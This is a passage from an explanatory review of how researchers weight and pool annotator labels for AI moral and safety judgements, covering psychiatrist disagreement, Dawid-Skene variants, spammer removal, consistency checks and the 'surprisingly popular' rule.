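Domain specialists have a stronger claim to extra weight, because their training covers facts and duties that others do not know. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined how far three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating chatbot responses. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as psychosis, addiction and suicidal thoughts, varying how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models produced 360 responses. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written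 it.

The main measure was single-rater reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or random error. It ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" (how clearly a chatbot states its limitations) to 0.295 for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Even correctness, the factor closest to a factual question, reached only 0.204. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556.

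These figures may exaggerate the disagreement. When the responses are all of similar quality, there is little real difference to detect, so reliability is low even if raters differ only slightly. The psychiatrists' ratings were typically about half a point from the panel's average, but they differed more on some of the most dangerous topics. The average deviation was 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychiatrists disagreed as much about responses that might reinforce hallucinations as about those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts.

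The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while Rater A's ratings were spread across 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2.

When the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards, Rater C explained that a response earned a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. C reasoned that a chatbot cannot know how isolated its users are or whom else they can consult. Without the interview, C would look like someone clicking the same button to finish early. Rater A thought it enough for a response to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy. Rater B cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer might make the person close the chat.

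Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies, and that longer training would not resolve the disagreement without forcing someone to give up a defensible position. The interviews support this for boundaries, where C's standard explains the pattern of ratings well. They are weaker evidence for the other factors, because people can invent a principle afterwards to justify judgements they made for other reasons. Each psychiatrist rated every response only once, so the researchers could not check whether they were self-consistent. Three people trained in the United States also cannot represent psychiatry, so the study shows that specialists with the same credential can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

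Psychiatrists may also have low competence on questions that seem to belong to their field. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Rater A put psychiatrists' accuracy at 54%, which would give a log-odds weight of 0.16. A psychiatrist's label on whether a response will lead to a suicide might therefore deserve little weight, even if their label on whether it misstates a drug's effects deserves a lot.

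### What a reliability model would do with the psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues did not fit a reliability model, but their figures for boundaries allow some predictions. If a developer labeled ratings of 3 or above "adequate" and lower ratings "inadequate", Rater A would call every response adequate and Rater C would call at least 92% of them inadequate, so Rater B would decide nearly every case under majority vote.

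The full Dawid-Skene method would give B a similar role. Rater A gives every response the same label, which provides no information about which responses are better, and C's labels vary very little. That leaves at most two informative annotators, and the method generally needs three, so we could not tell from the labels alone whether B was competent.

The simplified version, with one accuracy per annotator, would produce an answer, but not a sensible one. Suppose B called 70% of the responses adequate, with no relation to C's labels, and C called exactly 92% inadequate. The formula that recovered the accuracies of Ana, Ben and Chloe would then give these results:

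| Rater | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Infinite |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.08 | −2.44 |

With these weights, the developer would treat C's "inadequate" as evidence that a response was adequate. If B had called only 30% of responses adequate, the estimates for A and C would have been 0 and 0.92, so the result depends on whether B favors "adequate" or "inadequate". MACE, the model that separates trying from not trying, would probably estimate that C was barely trying.

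Keeping all five rating levels would preserve a little more information. C departed from the usual 2 on 28 responses, and those ratings may be C's most useful because they could identify the few responses that met C's standard or came close. A developer who wanted to know whether a chatbot had disclosed that it was an AI could ask that directly. C and A might then agree almost every time, though they would still disagree about whether a chatbot ought to disclose it.

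### Engineers, crowdworkers and the public

The best comparison of software engineers and crowdworkers is of their priorities rather than their accuracy. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 people who worked on AI. Each participant picked the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. They then judged how much particular values mattered in settings such as a clinic or a film-streaming service, and what developers should do when two values conflicted.

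The researchers removed anyone who failed more than one of four comprehension checks. This excluded 31% of the representative sample but only about 20% of both the crowdworkers and the AI practitioners, so by this modest test the crowdworkers were as careful as the professionals.

In the representative sample, 76% chose safety as one of their five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers chose similarly but picked accountability less often. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. They also tended to rate the values as less important in specific settings. All three groups resolved some conflicts the same way, such as by putting privacy ahead of performance. The public was almost equally divided between fairness and performance.

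These results favour crowdworkers over engineers for judging what the American public cares about. Technical knowledge does not help engineers judge this, and those who assume that others share their priorities will tend to make the same mistake as one another. Zhang and colleagues found that AI agents now complete many online surveys, so the case for crowdworkers may have weakened since 2022. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, so they were not a random sample.

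The survey cannot show which group is right about what developers ought to care about. The practitioners' greater concern for fairness might reflect experience with unfair systems, but part of it reflects their politics. Of the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27% of the difference over fairness. Giving engineers more weight for their technical skill would therefore also give more weight to their politics.

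A person's group also reveals little about their views. The researchers tried to predict each participant's rating of a value's importance from the setting and the participant's group, demographics, and experience with discrimination, machine learning and user research. Together these explained only 7% to 15% of the variation. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, found similar variety in interviews with 11 people who developed, marketed or sold AI agents. One software engineer put responsibility entirely on the customer, asking, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Another insisted that a human must make the final decision. A product manager appealed to morality instead, saying, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." Most participants kept much the same reasoning from one scenario to the next, so the differences between them were not just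 momentary. Eleven people are too few to show how common each approach is, but enough to show that a single weight for "engineers" would cover people who apply different standards.

### When experts agree because they trained together

The psychiatrists had the same credential but agreed poorly. A group of linguists agreed better despite having less formal authority over their question, which suggests that agreement depends more on a shared definition than on qualifications.

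*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collects German texts and marks passages that invoke a moral value to justify a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals" counts as moralizing, but a neutral report on child poverty research does not. To see how experience affects this judgement, five members of the project labelled the same 150 passages with the same detailed instructions. Three had worked on the project for over a year and were considered experts, and two were student assistants with a few months' experience. The experts labelled 38% of the passages as moralizing on average, while the students labelled 23% and 24%. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did.

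The experts may have learned to notice moral demands that a text only implies. A newcomer might miss, for instance, that "Women still earn less than men" can be a demand for equal pay. Becker and colleagues offer another explanation, that the project's definition is broader than the everyday one and people who know it well apply the label more widely. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment cannot separate them. Comparing the labels with the published corpus would not help much, because members of the same project decided what counts as moralizing in the corpus.

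Whether the experts deserve more weight depends on the purpose of the labels. They do if the developer wants annotators to extend the project's definition, because they are familiar with it. The students may be better judges of what ordinary readers would find moralizing, because their understanding of the word is closer to its everyday meaning. A reliability model cannot distinguish between these purposes, and would tend to favour whichever group made up most of the pool.

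One way to test for skill would be to recruit a second team of experts who had trained separately. If both teams found the same implied demands and could explain them to newcomers, shared training would be a less likely explanation for their agreement. Training annotators together for longer would not provide this evidence. Jafari and colleagues chose not to extend their training session partly because longer discussion might have led the psychiatrists to conform to one another.

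### Weights for each kind of question

The same person can deserve a large weight on one question and a small one on another. In the earlier example, the doctor is right about professional duties 90% of the time and each of the two crowdworkers is right 60% of the time. Suppose they must also judge whether most people would find a chatbot's advice callous, and the doctor is right 60% of the time and each crowdworker 80%. If the two questions are equally common, the doctor's overall accuracy is 75% and each crowdworker's is 70%.

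If a developer gave each person one weight based on overall accuracy, the doctor would get 1.10 and each crowdworker 0.85, so the crowdworkers could outvote the doctor on both questions. With separate weights, the doctor alone would decide questions of duty.

| Question | Accuracy with one weight per person | Accuracy with separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Professional duty | 79% | 90% |
| Callousness | 83% | 83% |

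The gain comes entirely from the questions where the doctor's training helps. Giving the doctor enough weight to outvote both crowdworkers on every question would also raise accuracy on duties to 90%, but it would lower accuracy on callousness to 60%.

Separate weights require more evidence. If a developer divides 20 gold questions per annotator among four topics, each reliability estimate uses only five answers and its standard error doubles, so the developer can't divide the questions too finely. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability for each factor before deciding how to pool the ratings, which would at least show where the raters diverge. A credential can supply some of the missing evidence if the developer applies it only to the questions it concerns. For example, the developer might start a doctor with 50 imaginary labels on professional duty, most of them correct, and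 none on callousness.

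## Moral and safety datasets: what reliability estimates do to real labels

Several research teams have applied the Dawid-Skene method and related methods to real moral and safety labels. These labels have no independent answer key, so the teams checked their results in other ways, such as against an outside expert, a deliberately random annotator or a list of suspected spammers.

### Experts and crowds on the same texts

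In an early comparison, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) collected hate speech labels from feminist and anti-racism activists and from crowdworkers, and found that the crowdworkers called tweets hate speech more often. The difference could mean that the crowdworkers raised false alarms or that the activists missed real cases. Waseem chose activists on the assumption that they were experts in the subject, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites later work in which experts and crowdworkers showed similar biases, so the two groups may also share some errors.

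Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, found the opposite pattern for chatbot safety. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. For the part called DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If a person answered "yes" to any question, that person's judgment counted as "unsafe". The company's trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% "unsafe" that the crowd labelled "safe", and 4% "safe" that the crowd labelled "unsafe".

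These experts also write the guidelines for annotators, so their labels partly reflect the company's own policy. But even if the experts were always right, agreement with the majority would be a poor measure of competence here. The researchers aimed for a sample with about equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts called half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority called only 24% unsafe (50 − 30 + 4). An annotator who labeled all 350 conversations "safe" without reading them would then have matched the majority on 76% of them, while the experts matched it on 66%.

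### Near-certainty from divided annotators

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran the Dawid-Skene method on DICES-350 and its larger companion dataset, DICES-990. Annotators often disagreed about these conversations, but the method gave one label a probability above 0.99 for 98% of the conversations in DICES-350 and 92% in DICES-990.

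This confidence comes from multiplying the evidence from many annotators as if they erred independently. Suppose both labels are equally common, and 20 annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.7, split 13 to 7 over a conversation. The majority leads by six votes, so the odds in its favour are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁶, or 161 to 1, a probability of 0.994. If the seven dissenters have a different idea of what is safe, the method gives a near-certain answer despite substantial disagreement.

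The method also attributed much of the disagreement to low annotator competence. It estimated that annotators recognised a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. When Kohli used ten annotators per conversation from DICES-350, their raw proportions were about seven times closer to the full pool's split than the method's probabilities were. This makes the method unsuitable for a developer who wants to know how opinion divides. Kohli acknowledges that the comparison cannot show that the method's labels were wrong, because it treats the full pool's split as the target.

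### Removing suspected spammers

Developers often use estimated reliability to decide which annotators to exclude. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on two datasets that still included the labels of suspected spammers. One was DICES-350, whose creators had marked 19 of the 123 annotators as unreliable. The other was a survey in which 207 crowdworkers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork. Its organisers had marked 40 of the workers as spammers.

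The researchers ranked the annotators by three scores and removed those at the bottom. The first score was the competence estimated by MACE, the model that allows for annotators who are not trying. The second was each annotator's average agreement with every other annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. The third came from CrowdTruth, a set of measures designed to allow for ambiguous items. Apart from some scaling, CrowdTruth calculates the quality Q of annotator i as

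U(i) = Σ_u s(i, u) × c(u)

W(i) = Σ_j,u s(i, j, u) × Q(j) × c(u)

Q(i) = U(i) × W(i)

Here s(i, u) is the similarity between the annotator's label for item u and everyone else's combined labels, s(i, j, u) is the similarity between the labels of annotators i and j, and c(u) is how much annotators agree about the item. Disagreeing with others on an ambiguous item therefore lowers an annotator's score less than disagreeing on a clear one. But agreement with highly rated annotators counts for more, so members of a large bloc that always votes together raise one another's scores.

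A method that removes nobody correctly classifies 104 of the 123 DICES annotators (85%) and 167 of the 207 survey respondents (81%). Removing a marked spammer adds one correct classification, and removing anyone else loses one, so a method is more accurate than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are marked spammers.

On DICES-350, MACE and average kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators. They did best at 2% to 4%, or about two to five people, which left at least 14 of the 19 marked annotators in the data. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody, and on the survey no method ever did better. Removing more people also tended to narrow the range of opinions and eventually pulled the average answers away from those of the honest annotators, though on the survey this drift was small below 5%.

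The methods removed dissenters because all three scores depend on agreement. A crowdworker with unusually good or bad experiences will give unusual answers to a survey about crowdwork, and those answers may be accurate. Most of the marked spammers had scores similar to honest annotators' scores. Once a method has removed the few spammers who stand out, honest people greatly outnumber the spammers who remain, so it mostly removes people with uncommon opinions.

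The spammers who did stand out were less random than the honest annotators, because they tended to repeat the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues added two kinds of simulated spammers: some answered at random, and others always chose the dataset's most common answer. All three methods were good at finding the random spammers. MACE also identified the second kind perfectly on DICES-350, but the other two methods struggled. On the survey, all three failed to find the second kind. Most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so a spammer who always chose it matched the answers MACE inferred and looked more competent than the honest respondents.

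The finding about real spammers results partly from how researchers identified them. Aroyo and colleagues marked annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, so the marked group was bound to include some very repetitive people. Spammers who varied their answers may have been missed, and honest annotators with a strict or lenient standard may have been marked. The psychiatrist who gave 92% of chatbot responses the same rating, and had a reason for it, could look much like a spammer. Of the 22 datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered, only these two were usable, so the best removal rate may be different for other datasets. They recommend combining labels with other evidence, such as working time and test questions with known answers.

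### Ranking annotators against an inferred truth

The largest of these studies, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), models disagreement about moral values. It uses three collections of texts labelled according to moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Annotators recorded which of these values each text expressed, not whether its view was right.

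| Texts | Annotators | Labels | Labels per text | Agreement across the five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 23 trained | 128,454 | 3.8 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Reddit comments | 6 trained | 61,226 | 3.4 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| News passages | 654 crowdworkers | 73,001 | 1.3 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

The agreement measure is 0 when annotators give the same answer half the time and 1 when they always do, so a score of 0.33 means they agreed about two thirds of the time. The trained annotators agreed more than the crowdworkers, but they had all learned the same instructions, and the two groups labeled different texts.

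Annotators can also agree often just because one label is far more common than the others. On one scale in *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of how well language models follow professional codes of ethics, a single label made up 98.2% of the annotators' answers. The pair of annotators who agreed least still agreed 94.9% of the time, but kappa was zero.

Skorski and Landowska fitted a Dawid-Skene model with weak priors. For a yes-or-no question, the prior on each row of an annotator's confusion matrix acts like two imaginary correct labels and half an incorrect one, which gives an expected accuracy of 80%. They then added a language model to the pool as one more annotator, refitted the Dawid-Skene model and ranked the language model among the people. They did this separately for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all released by 2025.

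The ranking used balanced accuracy, the average of an annotator's accuracy on texts that express a value and on texts that don't. People averaged between 62% and 76%, depending on the value and the collection. The language models usually ranked in the top quarter, but DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were only at the 43rd percentile for fairness in Reddit comments. That collection had only six human annotators, so moving one place in the ranking changes the percentile by about 14 points.

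The language models scored well mainly because they missed fewer values. They failed to mark 19.4% of the values that the method inferred to be present, while people failed to mark 52.7%. The models had a somewhat higher false alarm rate, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

These error rates are circular, because the method infers the correct labels from the annotators and then uses those labels to score the same annotators. The language model's own labels therefore help determine the labels it is scored against. Each news passage had only 1.3 human labels on average, so a model that labelled every passage supplied about 43% of the labels.

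Claude Sonnet 4 missed care in an estimated 5.3% of the Reddit comments that contained it and raised false alarms on 15.2% of the rest. The average person's estimated rates were 42.4% and 5.3%. When Claude marks care as absent, the odds against its presence rise by a factor of 0.848 ÷ 0.053, or 16. When an average person marks it as present, the odds in favour rise by a factor of 0.576 ÷ 0.053, or about 11. If the two disagree in this way, the evidence favours Claude's label, and the person's label is more likely to be treated as a false alarm.

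On the tweets and Reddit comments, the language models' miss and false-alarm rates were nearly equal, but on the crowd-labelled news passages their miss rate was 8.7 percentage points higher than their false-alarm rate. Skorski and Landowska suggest that this is because the consensus there was estimated from many more "conservative / biased annotators". Their explanation is not fully convincing, since a crowd that overlooked moral content should have caused the models more false alarms, not more misses. Even so, they accept that a model's estimated accuracy depends on who else is in the pool.

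The researchers asked an independent expert to examine posts in which a language model had found much more moral content than people had. The expert sided with the model in most cases. In one post, the writer asked whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator marked any moral language in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. The expert's verdicts support the claim that people overlook implied values, but they cover only cases where the model found more. A fuller check would use more than one expert and include posts where people saw a value that the model missed.

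Other researchers are more cautious about what agreement with people can establish. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* uses the majority label as a practical point of comparison and states that it is not moral truth. *TenetBench* likewise treats agreement between its automated judge and a human panel as showing that the two give the same labels, not that either is right.

### Pooling moral scores between 0 and 1

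A label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" doesn't show how acceptable something is. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Dawid-Skene approach to scores from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable). The annotators were language models, and the data were 42,501 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model scored a short summary of every dilemma from five moral perspectives, including duty (deontology) and overall benefit (utilitarianism).

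The method assumes that each case is either acceptable (k = 1) or unacceptable (k = 0). Model m's scores for each type of case follow a bell curve with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, cut off at 0 and 1:

f_k(a) = N(a; μ_k, σ_k²) ÷ [Φ_k(1) − Φ_k(0)]

N is the height of the ordinary bell curve at score a. Φ_k(x) is the share of that curve below x, so the division makes the part between 0 and 1 add up to one. If both types of case are equally common at the start, the probability that a case is acceptable is

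γ = ∏ f_1(a_m) ÷ [∏ f_1(a_m) + ∏ f_0(a_m)]

where ∏ multiplies over the models. The method then re-estimates each model's curve, counting every case in proportion to γ:

μ_1 = Σ γa ÷ Σ γ

σ_1² = Σ γ(a − μ_1)² ÷ Σ γ

The curve for unacceptable cases uses 1 − γ instead. As in the original method, the two steps alternate until the figures settle.

A model has more influence if its two curves are narrow and far apart. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.658 on cases inferred to be acceptable and 0.418 on the others, while Llama 2 13B averaged 0.529 and 0.401. Given the estimated spreads, a score of 0.4 from GPT-4o mini shifts the odds against acceptability by a factor of about 6.7. The same score from Llama 2 shifts them by a factor of only 1.6, because Llama 2 often gives such scores to acceptable cases too.

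To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a simulated annotator that gave every case a 0 or a 1 at random. Under simple averaging, this annotator agreed with the pooled verdict more than any of the four real models, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement out of 100) between 72 and 81. The real models gave mostly middling scores, so the random annotator often decided the result. If four models average 0.55, adding a 0 lowers the average to 0.44 and adding a 1 raises it to 0.64. Under the new method, the random annotator's F1 scores fell to between 42 and 56, and the real models' scores changed by less than 0.1.

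This is good evidence that the method can discount noise, but the test included neither a model with a coherent minority view nor several models that had learned the same mistake.

Yuan and colleagues say their framework "emphasizes coherence over correctness" because everyday dilemmas seldom have objectively correct answers. They still try to distinguish plausible alternative views from systematic departures that probably reflect a misunderstanding. The estimated means and spreads cannot reveal the difference, since a model with a plausible alternative interpretation of duty may produce the same figures as one with a mistaken interpretation.

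The researchers also adjusted how Llama 2 represents the word "deontology" to bring the model's judgements closer to the pooled ones. The model's F1 score on deontology rose from 38 to 59, which they take as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. However, a model could learn a consistent mistake in the same way.

Their comparison with people was more independent. On 400 dilemmas rated by online participants, the pooled verdict matched the human one 56% of the time for duty and 61% for overall benefit. Agreement rose to 68% and 78% on dilemmas that participants considered totally moral or totally immoral. In one of ten separate cases, Asian and European annotator groups both approved of an uncle who traded in the games console he had given his nephews after they neglected school for it. The language models disapproved because he had not asked for the boys' consent. The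 participants were not experts, so the comparison cannot show whose judgement was better, but it shows that a consensus among models can differ considerably from ordinary opinion.

### Learning each annotator's perspective

A model can learn to predict how each annotator would label an item, instead of inferring one true label. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) did this in *Learning Moral Diversity*, using the same tweets as Skorski and Landowska. NUTMEG, described earlier, estimates one answer for each group rather than for each annotator.

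The researchers started with BERT, an older language model that converts a text into numbers, and trained it to decide whether a tweet expressed the positive side of a moral value, the negative side or neither. They then added an "annotator layer". In its simpler form, the layer adds three numbers for each annotator to the model's scores for the three options:

adjusted scores = scores from the text + annotator's tendencies

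The simple form gives each annotator one number per label option, which is positive for the harm option if the annotator readily sees harm in a tweet. This adds only 69 numbers for 23 annotators. The complex form gives each annotator a separate set of weights for features of the text, so two people can differ over some kinds of tweet and agree about others. Averaged over the five values, the F1 score for predicting individual labels was 62.6 without the layer, 66.8 with the simple form and 72.8 with the complex form. Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable and not just carelessness.

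Predictable disagreement need not reflect a moral perspective, however. The simple model performed about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced the learned tendencies with figures for how often each annotator used each label. The model may have learned mostly how readily people mark moral content at all. The interpretation has also changed. *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, Ren's abstract for a 2025 conference, presented a similar layer as a measure of annotators' reliability against a hidden truth. The 2026 paper describes such differences as perspectives, and the labels can support either description.

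The approach is less suited to developers who need a single answer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not provide a strong mechanism for producing high-quality aggregated predictions". When they predicted all 23 annotators' labels for each tweet and averaged them, the simple form matched the pooled human labels about as well as ordinary BERT, but the complex form did substantially worse. One reason is that the model had to guess how annotators would label tweets on topics those annotators had never seen.

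Some sets of annotators had no tweets in common. This also affects Skorski and Landowska's ranking, because the language model they were ranking was the only link between those sets.

A developer could use an annotator layer to predict how each doctor or ethicist would label a new output, then pool only the predictions relevant to the question. This would help when specialists have time to label only a small share of the outputs. The developer would still have to choose whose predictions to include and how much weight to give them.

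## Experiments with weights that do not depend on agreement with the majority

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge annotators without comparing their labels with everyone else's. Some methods test whether annotators are consistent, can predict other people's answers or argue well. Others let the developer or the participants decide openly whose judgement should count.

### Predicting an annotator's labels from their other labels

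If an annotator applies a stable standard, a few of their labels should be enough to predict the rest. *ARTICLE* (Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues, 2024) tests this with Mistral-7B, a small language model. For each annotator, the model read ten comments that the annotator had labelled "offensive" or "non-offensive", then predicted the annotator's other labels. The researchers removed annotators for whom the predictions had an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, below a cut-off. Annotators with unusual views can pass this test, and nobody else needs to have labelled the same comments. The researchers then pooled the remaining labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

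The researchers used 20,000 comments from a large social media dataset and 2,338 YouTube comments labelled by 726 people. With a cut-off of 0.45, they kept about 70% of the annotators in the first dataset and 55% in the second. They measured how well Mistral predicted each group's pooled labels and compared the results with those for annotators selected using CrowdTruth, the agreement-based method described earlier.

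| Group | Social media, CrowdTruth | Social media, *ARTICLE* | YouTube, CrowdTruth | YouTube, *ARTICLE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

This comparison favours *ARTICLE*, because Mistral selected the predictable annotators and then predicted their pooled labels. Removing annotators whose labels Mistral predicts poorly could raise these figures even if those annotators were the best judges in the pool.

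When two language models were each used to flag the less predictable half of the annotators, at least three quarters of the people flagged were the same. Both sets overlapped much less with the set flagged by CrowdTruth. The method therefore seems to measure something other than agreement with the majority, and different language models measure it similarly.

The method may not be measuring consistency, however. Dutta and colleagues describe an annotator who labelled two comments opposing government control of abortion. The annotator chose "offensive" for the comment whose writer also disapproved of abortion and of riots, and "non-offensive" for the one whose writer insulted religious conservatives. The researchers call this inconsistent, but a committed supporter of abortion rights might choose both labels on principle. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot yet reliably distinguish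 justified disagreement from inconsistency. An ethicist whose verdicts depend on fine distinctions could also be hard to predict from ten examples.

The scores are also imprecise. Annotators in the social media dataset typically labelled 20 comments, which leaves ten for the test. Suppose an annotator called four of the ten offensive, and the model identified two of these and wrongly flagged one other comment. If F1 is calculated for the offensive class, the score is 0.57. If the model had missed one more offensive comment, the score would have been 0.33, and the researchers would have removed the annotator.

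### Asking the same question again

A more direct test of consistency is to repeat questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose checking whether annotators give the same answer at different times, under different wordings, and when the two responses they are comparing swap places. For each check, the score is the share of matching answers:

T = (1/n) × Σ 1[first answer = second answer]

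Here n is the number of repeated questions, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. On a 100-point scale, answers might count as matching if they are within 15 points of each other. The same formula gives F for reworded questions and O for reordered ones. A fourth score, C, is the correlation between an annotator's answers to different questions about the same value. The developer can combine the four scores as

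R = w₁T + w₂F + w₃O + w₄C

where the developer chooses the weights w, or can use the lowest of the four scores. An annotator who scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 would get 0.75 with equal weights and 0.5 under the stricter rule. To use R in training a reward model, the developer multiplies each annotator's contribution to the training error by that annotator's R.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the simplest version, repeating 5% of items, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, although each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items for a usable score. Rewording and reordering items could also detect the kind of order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers.

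But R does not estimate competence. If an annotator is right with probability p and errs at random each time, their two answers to the same yes-or-no question will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table compares this score with the log-odds weight the annotator deserves, assuming that harmful and acceptable outputs are equally common.

| Annotator | Repeated answers that match | Log-odds weight |
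|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, with random slips | 0.82 | 2.197 |
| Right 60% of the time, with random slips | 0.52 | 0.405 |
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always applies a false rule that gives the wrong answer on 30% of outputs | 1.00 | 0.847 |
| Always answers "no" | 1.00 | 0 |

If the score were used directly as a weight, a guesser would get half as much influence as someone who always answers "no", though neither provides any information. The person who always answers "no" and the person with the false rule would also both get more weight than the best annotator. A bigot who condemns every member of some group would also score perfectly.

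A developer can correct for guessing by subtracting the matches expected by chance. The developer can also reverse some questions to catch people who always answer "no". Someone who answers "no" to both "Is this advice harmful?" and "Is this advice acceptable?" has contradicted themselves, unless they can explain a middle position. Neither correction would expose an annotator who is consistently bigoted. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient.

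Researchers looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot conversations, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were, also on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that used different technical terms. Rewording can therefore test knowledge as well as care, since someone who knew how reactors work would have been more likely to notice that the two requests were equivalent.

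The more consistent half of the annotators also rated the PluriHarms requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. The researchers report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency biases the pooled labels towards leniency.

This conclusion depends on how they measured consistency. For these results, they divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. But requests on the same theme can deserve different ratings. An annotator who gives 0 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 100 to a request for instructions will look less consistent than one who gives 100 to anything that mentions self-harm. The harsher ratings may therefore come partly from people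 who apply blanket rules. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether weighting by consistency improves reward models.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is the state's best-known city. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many people will get it wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this knowledge by asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. They call this the "surprisingly popular" answer.

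The rule could rescue the two ethicists in the earlier example, who knew that a patient's refusal was decisive when six crowdworkers did not. Suppose that, on one disputed output, the crowdworkers answer "acceptable" and expect 90% of people to agree. The ethicists answer "harmful" but expect 80% to answer "acceptable", because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for "acceptable" is

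(6 × 90% + 2 × 80%) ÷ 8 = 87.5%

Only 75% gave that answer. "Harmful" got 25% of the votes when people had expected 12.5%, so the rule selects it even though it lost the vote six to two. The rule works on this one output without any record of the ethicists' earlier answers.

The mathematical argument for the rule involves two possible worlds, one where the correct answer is "no" and one where it is "yes". Suppose 60% of people would answer "yes" in the first world and 90% in the second. People know these figures but not which world they are in, so they predict that the share of "yes" answers will be somewhere between the two. The actual share will be lower than predicted if the correct answer is "no" (about 60%) and higher if it is "yes" (about 90%).

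This requires people to have a realistic idea of how others would answer in each world, and each answer must be more common when it is correct than when it is not. The proof also assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that the sample is large, so a panel of eight is only an illustration. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence alone are not enough to identify the correct answer, because two questions can produce identical votes and confidence but have opposite correct answers.

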